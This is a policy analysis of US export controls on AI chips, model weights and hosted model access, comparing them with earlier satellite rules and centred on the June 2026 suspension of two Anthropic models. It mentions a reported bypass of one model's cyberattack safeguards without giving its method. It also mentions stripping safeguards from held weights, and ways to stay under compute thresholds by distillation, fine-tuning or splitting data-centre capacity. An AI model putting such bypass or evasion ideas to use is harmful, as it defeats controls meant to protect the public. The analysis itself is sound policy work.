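The easier review covers only exports from the United States. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to sending the same chip to China directly from Taiwan, where Nvidia's supplier makes it, or to a Chinese company's data center in Singapore. Shipping through the United States makes the laboratory test possible and lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff.

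The table shows how the January and November rules treat several sales. Unless noted, it assumes that the buyer does not rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

| Sale | Treatment |
|---|---|
| B200s to a French company in France | No license |
| B200s to a French data center that will give Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP | License, decided case by case |
| B200s to an American company's data center in Malaysia | No license, but monthly reports |
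| B200s to a Malaysian company in Malaysia | License |
| H200s from the United States to a company in China | License, decided case by case if the seller meets the conditions |
| H200s to a Chinese company's data center in Singapore | License, with a presumption of denial |
| B200s to China | License, with a presumption of denial |

An American license has not been enough to complete a sale to China. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing then restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries under Chinese import licenses came only in August.

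Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping them, and did not explain why. The January 2026 terms remain in the regulations, but the main seller is not using them.

### Limits on one satellite and on many chips

The satellite and chip rules both use numbers that an engineer can check, such as a telescope's aperture or a chip's TPP. These numbers do not depend on who buys the product, so two exporters should classify the same product in the same way.

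The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also gives a default classification to chips whose classification is uncertain, much as the satellite catch-all did for unnamed parts. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a factory to presume that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a unless an approved party or other evidence shows otherwise. The November rule left designers in countries that need a license with fewer ways to overcome this presumption. The default suits chips better than the catch-all suited satellite parts such as brackets, because it applies only to advanced processors and the factory can check what they do.

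The comparison between satellites and chips weakens when a customer buys many units. A hundred satellites with 0.35-meter telescopes can photograph more places than one, but an ordinary group of them can't capture finer detail. Chips are much easier to combine: seven H20s have slightly more TPP than one H100, although they lose some speed passing data between them. A limit on each chip therefore raises the cost of a powerful system but doesn't set a firm limit on the system's total performance.

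State faced this problem on a small scale in 2014, when it kept on the munitions list satellites that work together as one "virtual" satellite. BIS has done something similar by counting linked data centers together. But a satellite's designers decide early whether it will fly in such a formation, whereas a cloud company can connect or separate its chips by changing its network. An operator with three unconnected sites could rent Chinese customers 700 H100s at each site and stay below the threshold at all three. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power they sell to these customers.

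### Allies and foreign companies

Chip exporters now have less paperwork for close allies than satellite exporters had in 2014. In 2014, a French buyer of a satellite bracket had to sign a statement under STA, but a French company can now buy thousands of B200s for its own use without a license or a statement. STA also gave BIS a record of who received satellite parts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given BIS comparable information about chips, and the rule's removal leaves BIS more dependent on what sellers choose to find out.

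In countries where chip exports need individual licenses, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can instead approve a data center in advance under its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Suppliers can then ship chips there without a license for each sale, and the data center accepts inspections and reporting in return. This is stricter than STA because BIS approves the buyer and not just the country.

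The zero *de minimis* rule carries over almost directly to AI chips. A foreign company cannot escape the data center control by building American chips into its own servers, just as a French satellite maker could not send China a satellite containing a single 9x515 bracket. The effect on suppliers will probably differ, because the satellite maker could replace the bracket with a European one at little cost, while the chips are the most valuable part of an AI server and few suppliers can match them. BIS also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, so moving production does not by itself remove them from its control.

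Satellite rules normally count a European company with Chinese investors as European. Chip rules are stricter about ownership because they also depend on where the ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese company cannot avoid them by forming a subsidiary in Singapore. Investors who own a minority share or hide their ownership through other companies are still hard to identify.

The greatest legal difference concerns exports to China. Congress banned exports of the transferred satellites to China and let only the president waive the ban. BIS made H200 sales to China possible by changing its own review policy without first asking for public comment, and it could reverse the change in the same way.

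### Monitoring chips after a sale

Satellites are few and easy to find. Defense Department monitors can attend a launch, and the satellite then stays in a known orbit. AI chips are harder to track because chips of one model are nearly identical and a buyer can move a server to another country in an ordinary crate. AsiaOne cites a report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

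If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips in the quarter that brought in $2.4 billion, the average price would have been $4,000, but an H200 normally costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sales or the estimate is too high. Even 60,000 chips would be more than inspectors could follow one by one.

The evidence of smuggling is substantial, though indirect. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, roughly 1,500 times the power of the 95 H100 servers. Part of the evidence is that, in trade statistics, China reports receiving servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending.

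Much of that gap has an innocent explanation. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it first goes, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no license. But servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far above that of ordinary servers. Those prices are difficult to explain without a large number of AI chips. SemiAnalysis puts this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026, though it sells the underlying data and its larger estimate relies on private sources.

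The data center rule relies on suppliers' knowledge of their customers. Suppliers must investigate who owns the companies that rent the chips, but a customer can use a front company or hide what it is computing. A cloud company also has to control who logs in every day for as long as it owns the chips, whereas the buyer of a satellite part under STA promises not to pass the part on.

Remote use also leaves a gap inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. The deemed export rule does not close this gap, because using a chip remotely does not reveal how to make one.

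### How quickly the limits age

Chip limits become outdated faster than the aperture limit did because the products themselves change. The aperture limit became outdated because more companies bought better telescopes. A telescope with a 0.35-meter aperture will still resolve the same detail in 2040 as it did in 2014. Nvidia's leading data center chip, by contrast, had a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992 in 2020, 15,832 in 2022 and 36,000 in 2024, a sevenfold increase in four years.

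As chips become more powerful, a fixed limit on rented computing power allows fewer of them. It takes 758 H100s to exceed 12,000,000 TPP but only 334 B200s, and a future chip could bring the number below 100. The limit on direct sales also becomes stricter, because the H200 falls further behind the best American chips each year. Neither limit has an expiry date or adjusts automatically.

BIS has revised its chip rules much more often than State revised the aperture limit, which took almost 32 months to change. The faster changes have caused their own problems. The H20 went from legal to restricted and back within a few months, and BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before most of it applied. For satellites, the agencies published proposals a year before the final rules and gave most exporters 180 days to prepare. The November 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published, with comments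 due by January 19, 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's official term for AI, says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

The faster aging of chips weakens one argument for keeping limits strict. State could reasonably worry that it would never recover a telescope exported by mistake, but a chip loses much of its military and commercial value within a few years. Any models its owner trained on it would remain, however.

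### Sales to allies and sales to China

Supporters of selling chips to China argue that a ban costs American companies revenue and gives Chinese companies a protected market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The satellite industry made a similar argument, pointing to customers who bought European parts to avoid American rules. Supporters of chip sales also argue that selling China a chip one generation behind keeps its companies using American products while the best chips stay outside China.

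Opponents want to deny Chinese AI companies computing power to preserve the American lead. They can point out that a bracket sold to a Chinese satellite maker would add almost nothing to China's capabilities, whereas an H200 adds the computing power that the controls are meant to limit. BIS says that advanced models could help China develop weapons and conduct cyber-espionage.

The 1248 report supported releasing satellite items that other countries already sold, because American controls could not keep buyers from getting them. The case for selling the H200 would be similar if Chinese chips matched its performance and were available in sufficient numbers. James reports that domestic chips already dominate the Chinese market. But Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips abroad, and others have apparently paid smugglers for them, which they would have little reason to do if domestic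 chips met their needs. Beijing's import limits may be as much the reason for Chinese chipmakers' market share as the quality of their products.

Direct sales to China therefore do not clearly pass the test. In the $2.4 billion quarter, the licenses preserved American revenue but did so by delivering computing power to China. Several Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in 2026, according to AsiaOne. That is about 13 times the amount at which a foreign data center serving them would need a license.

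Graduated controls are more likely to work in third countries, where a supplier can often find another customer. After the November rule, sellers told "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing power, that they would not supply chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. The sellers were stricter than the rule, which requires no license below 12,000,000 TPP. The magnet supplier that refused a Canadian customer under the satellite rules was similarly cautious.

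The early cost looks modest. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, reports that thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips went up for sale, Asian data centers were looking for American customers, and B300 rental prices had fallen about 7 percent in a month. The small fall suggests that other buyers want most of the chips. But the rule had been in force for only a week, and data centers already serving Chinese companies have until February to obtain licenses. If BIS approves most of their applications, the rule will mainly produce a record of who uses the chips, but if it refuses them, American suppliers will need other customers to replace the Chinese demand.

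## Applying the design to model weights

AI chips have to be physically shipped, but model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are a file that a company can copy in minutes and send abroad without going through customs. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

Most users send prompts to a model running on its developer's servers and get answers back, without ever receiving the file containing its weights. This is called hosted access. The US government has tried to control each once, the file in January 2025 and hosted access in June 2026.

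### The one entry for weights

The AI Diffusion Rule added an entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations. That is about 8,000 H100s running for a year at the speed assumed earlier for rented chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to control weights because the other parts of a model are often public or easier to reconstruct. A person who holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily. BIS used the amount of computing as a proxy for a model's capability, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It did not set a lower limit because less powerful models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. The 1248 report had used similar reasoning for releasing satellites.

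The rule included a method for counting operations. In a simple network with N weights, processing one piece of training data takes about 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 17 trillion pieces of data takes about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the limit.

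BIS anticipated that developers could get around the count of training operations through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. The new model can reproduce much of the existing model's ability with far less computing. If more than 10 percent of the new model's training operations used unpublished data from a single closed model, the developer had to add the closed model's training operations to the count. A small model distilled from a controlled one would therefore normally need a license too.

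The entry required a license for every destination, including Canada. Under the rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a new license exception let companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries hold weights anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5 if the storage site met set security standards. BIS would presumptively deny licenses to everyone else. License Exception STA, which covers most satellite parts, was not available for weights.

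BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) questioned whether foreign developers would learn of this claim or submit to it.

No company ever had to comply with the entry. The head of BIS told enforcement staff in May 2025 to ignore the whole rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, and BIS removed the entry in November 2026.

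### The June 2026 letter

The American company Anthropic released two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, it received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before any foreign person anywhere could access either model. This included foreign citizens in the United States who were not permanent residents, among them some Anthropic employees.

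Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown shortly after midnight in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

On June 26 a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic described the partners as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but it did not extend to Fable 5.

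Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models on June 30. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments that Anthropic made in return:

- to look for security risks and address them
- to work with the government on protocols for these and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick said the department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company broke these commitments.

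Some accounts get the dates wrong. ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026) dates the shutdown to June 9, the day of the release. Mayer Brown's dates for the two letters are two weeks apart, but it describes the gap as one week. Anthropic announced on the evening of June 30 that Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day, but other accounts say it returned on June 30.

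### The government's reasons and the company's objections

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated the problem. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) records this account, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

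Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, does this kind of assessment. The State, Defense and Energy departments did not formally review the letter because is-informed letters, unlike license applications, do not require their review.

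In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known software weaknesses, which other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that no developer could yet make safeguards that nobody could defeat, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of leading models.

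Outsiders could not settle this disagreement because the government did not publish its evidence. Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most useful part of its answer, because if competing models had the same ability, restricting two models would not have kept that ability from anyone. But Anthropic's statement covered only the one demonstration it had seen, and officials may have worried about what a better bypass would allow.

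Anthropic did not object to government control as such. Two days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing of powerful models, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. The company wanted Congress to create a legal process with clear technical standards.

BIS had often used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says such letters often come before a broader public rule. It found the letter to Anthropic unprecedented in breadth because the letter applied to foreign nationals everywhere. Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. That same month,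 the government asked OpenAI, a competitor, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, but it did so without an export control letter.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The letter relied on two legal powers. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither power clearly covers ordinary chatbot use by foreign civilians, such as a Canadian accountant.

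Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, dangerous answers, and any use of the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when someone sends a prompt, so controlling them would affect some of the company's foreign employees but no ordinary users.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the most detailed argument against treating access as an export. Under the EAR, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release. A user who sends a prompt sees the answer but not the weights, the code or the model's design.

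BIS's earlier advice on rented computing power also counts against treating access as an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown points out that BIS would hardly need such a bill if it already had the authority.

The government's supporters can answer, as Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, that export controls have always covered intangible technology. Distillation gives them a more specific argument, because a foreign laboratory could do it with hosted access alone. The Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

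Some of a model's answers might be controlled technology. The EAR cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, and a model could produce that information on request. Rozenshtein considers this argument plausible, but it supports controls on particular kinds of answers. The letter named the two models without specifying which controlled items their answers might help someone make.

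The EAR also exclude published information, and Harvard Law Review suggests that this could have helped Anthropic because its models were so widely available. But to show that it had published Fable 5, Anthropic would have to argue that giving people access spreads the model itself, which it would have to deny in its other defense, that it had exported nothing.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Anthropic chose to cooperate instead of going to court. The argument against treating access as an export seems stronger, given BIS's earlier advice. The November 2026 chip rule avoided the question by controlling the chips themselves.

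### The two attempts compared

ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations when BIS sent the June letter. Enforcing it would not have achieved what the government wanted, because the entry did not restrict hosted access. The table compares how the two measures would have treated a closed model above the 10²⁶ limit.

| Case | ECCN 4E091, if BIS had enforced it | June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|
| A French company stores the weights at an approved site in France | No individual license | License |
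| An Indian company receives the weights | License, with a presumption of denial | License |
| A Chinese company receives the weights | License, with a presumption of denial | License |
| A Canadian citizen on the developer's permanent staff in California works with the weights | No license | License |
| A user in Japan sends the model a prompt | No license | License |

Like the satellite rules, the first measure set a technical limit and treated allies differently. It also left hosted access uncontrolled, just as the EAR do not control a satellite's raw images.

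The June letter had only one level of control, which applied equally to Japan and China. The old munitions rules for satellites were similar, but they exempted some exports to Canada.

### Measuring what a model can do

An engineer can measure a telescope's aperture but can't determine the number of training operations from a file of weights, because the file shows how many weights there are but not how much data the developer used. An official would have to rely on the developer's records, much as an exporter needs old design documents to show that a satellite part was not "specially designed".

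The number of training operations also measures effort, so two models with the same total can differ greatly in ability. BIS acknowledged that developers of closed models had private methods that produced more capable models with the same amount of computing. As such methods improve, a model can be dangerous even if its training stays under the limit.

Fine-tuning, a shorter round of additional training, creates another gap. The 2025 rule excluded models made by fine-tuning a published model, as long as the additional training used no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. A developer could use 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take about 1,600 H100s a year, to train a published model to find software flaws. The new weights would need no license even if the developer kept them secret.

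Testing models directly would solve some of these problems. A government laboratory could give each model a fixed set of tasks, and the government could control any model that scores above a published level. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, an existing temporary category on the Commerce list, to publish such technical limits for all developers.

The tests would have to differ for weights and hosted access. Someone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards, so the laboratory should test the model without them. The danger of a hosted model depends on its safeguards, which its developer can strengthen or weaken in a day, so its test result could quickly go out of date.

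### Telling destinations and recipients apart

If a French buyer breaks its promise and sends a satellite bracket to China, China gets only that bracket. Model weights can be copied, and those of a model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up about 2 terabytes, small enough for a portable drive. One dishonest employee could give copies to any number of people, and BIS would have no means of getting them back.

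The country of the first recipient therefore matters less for weights than how well the recipient protects them. STA relies mainly on a buyer's signed statement, but the 2025 rule required allied companies to keep the weights on dedicated machines, screen staff with access to the data center and guard against theft by insiders.

The rule also required the company to restrict users to narrow functions, such as asking questions, if an interface could release the whole file within six months. For a 2-terabyte file, that covers any connection faster than about 127 kilobytes per second, which is slow for an ordinary office network.

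These safeguards seem better suited to weights than anything in the satellite rules, but they would have applied only to copies that a company exported. The rule did not require a developer to meet the standards for weights it kept in the United States, although a foreign intelligence service could try to steal them there too.

Hosted access is easier to control than a satellite in one respect. A manufacturer cannot take back a satellite after delivering it, whereas Anthropic cut off every user within hours. But the June letter depended on each person's nationality, which a company selling subscriptions rarely knows.

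A rule based on the customer's country and corporate ownership would be more practical, because companies already collect some of this information for billing. Users in prohibited countries could still disguise their location or buy access through someone else. But the provider can keep checking for this, while the seller of a bracket usually cannot track it after delivery.

An allied exception for hosted access could also approve organizations by name, as BIS now does for private satellite buyers in the United Arab Emirates. The June 26 letter approved American organizations by name, which showed that Commerce could separate trusted users from others once it had a list. The letter offered nothing to companies in allied countries.

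### Published weights

The exclusion of published information has no close equivalent for satellites, because they are physical objects. Under the 2025 rule, an American developer needed a license to send weights to a company in India, but not to post the same weights on the internet, where people in any country, including India and China, could download them. The rule stated that none of its security conditions prevented intentional publication.

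BIS accepted this because it knew of no published model above the 10²⁶ limit and judged that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. The first reason would no longer apply if even one model above the limit were published.

Removing the exclusion would hurt researchers, who rely on published models, and a ban on American releases would not apply to developers abroad who train on chips outside US control. BIS could claim jurisdiction over foreign models trained on controlled chips, but it would have to enforce that claim after the file had spread. Export controls on weights could therefore slow the spread of closed models, but they could not stop a developer from giving a model away.

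### Relaxing the limit

The 2025 rule addressed the problem that had made the satellite aperture limit outdated. Besides the fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations, it had a floor that rose as published models improved. To set this floor, officials would estimate how many operations the best published methods would need to match the most capable published model, as judged by widely used tests. Closed models trained with fewer operations would need no license.

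If matching the best published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, no new rule would be needed to free a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ from control.

The floor was flawed because it compared models by the computing used to train them rather than by their ability. A developer with better private methods could use 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model well ahead of any published one, and that model would escape control even though the rule was meant to cover models of that kind. Comparing test scores would avoid this.

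Commerce lifted the June restrictions in only 18 days, but through private negotiation, so other developers could not tell from the outcome what they would have to do to avoid a similar letter. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process. Under that process, which President Trump established by executive order on June 2, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release.

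### The case for and against graduated control

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government has no standard way to assess security risks in leading models and no proportionate response when it finds one. A graduated scheme would provide both. After finding a flaw, officials could require extra monitoring, limit the affected functions or restrict the model to approved organizations while the developer worked on a fix. Hospitals and banks in allied countries would not lose a service overnight because of a problem involving hackers elsewhere.

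Critics doubt that any such scheme can work. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has flaws that need repair, so a government that treats each flaw as a security crisis could shut down any AI laboratory. This is a good objection to the June letter, but a published severity threshold would largely answer it.

The more serious objection is that foreign open models make control futile. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) points out that the day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and run. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, Chinese open models accounted for less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

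These facts show that customers have alternatives, but not that the alternatives are equally capable, since OpenRouter users may choose a model because it is cheap. Z.ai must also have trained GLM-5.2 long before June 12, so the letter could have affected how Z.ai marketed the model but not its decision to build it.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also warn that the shutdown taught foreign customers not to depend on American AI. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and a reason to develop their own systems. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as free of export control risk, much as satellites had been advertised as "ITAR-free". The effect of those satellites on American sales was never clear.

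Their argument about staff is weaker. They say a ban on foreign nationals would deny most engineers at American laboratories access to their own models, because up to 70 percent of the technical staff are foreign-born. But many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the ban did not cover. The ban could still have excluded some of the people best able to repair the flaw, at least until the second letter exempted them.

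The 1248 report's test of whether buyers can get an equivalent elsewhere also applies to model weights, and the answer depends on the ability in question. If open models already find software flaws as well as Mythos 5 does, restricting Mythos 5 mainly hurts its American developer, but a restriction can delay access to that ability by several months if open models are that far behind.

BIS argued in 2025 that controls would delay the spread of model weights, giving developers time to understand each generation of models and prepare safeguards. If a model is good at finding software flaws, the people who maintain the software could use that time to fix them, but only if they get the model first. In June 2026 the government did the reverse, leaving the organizations that defend American infrastructure without access to Mythos 5 for the first two weeks.
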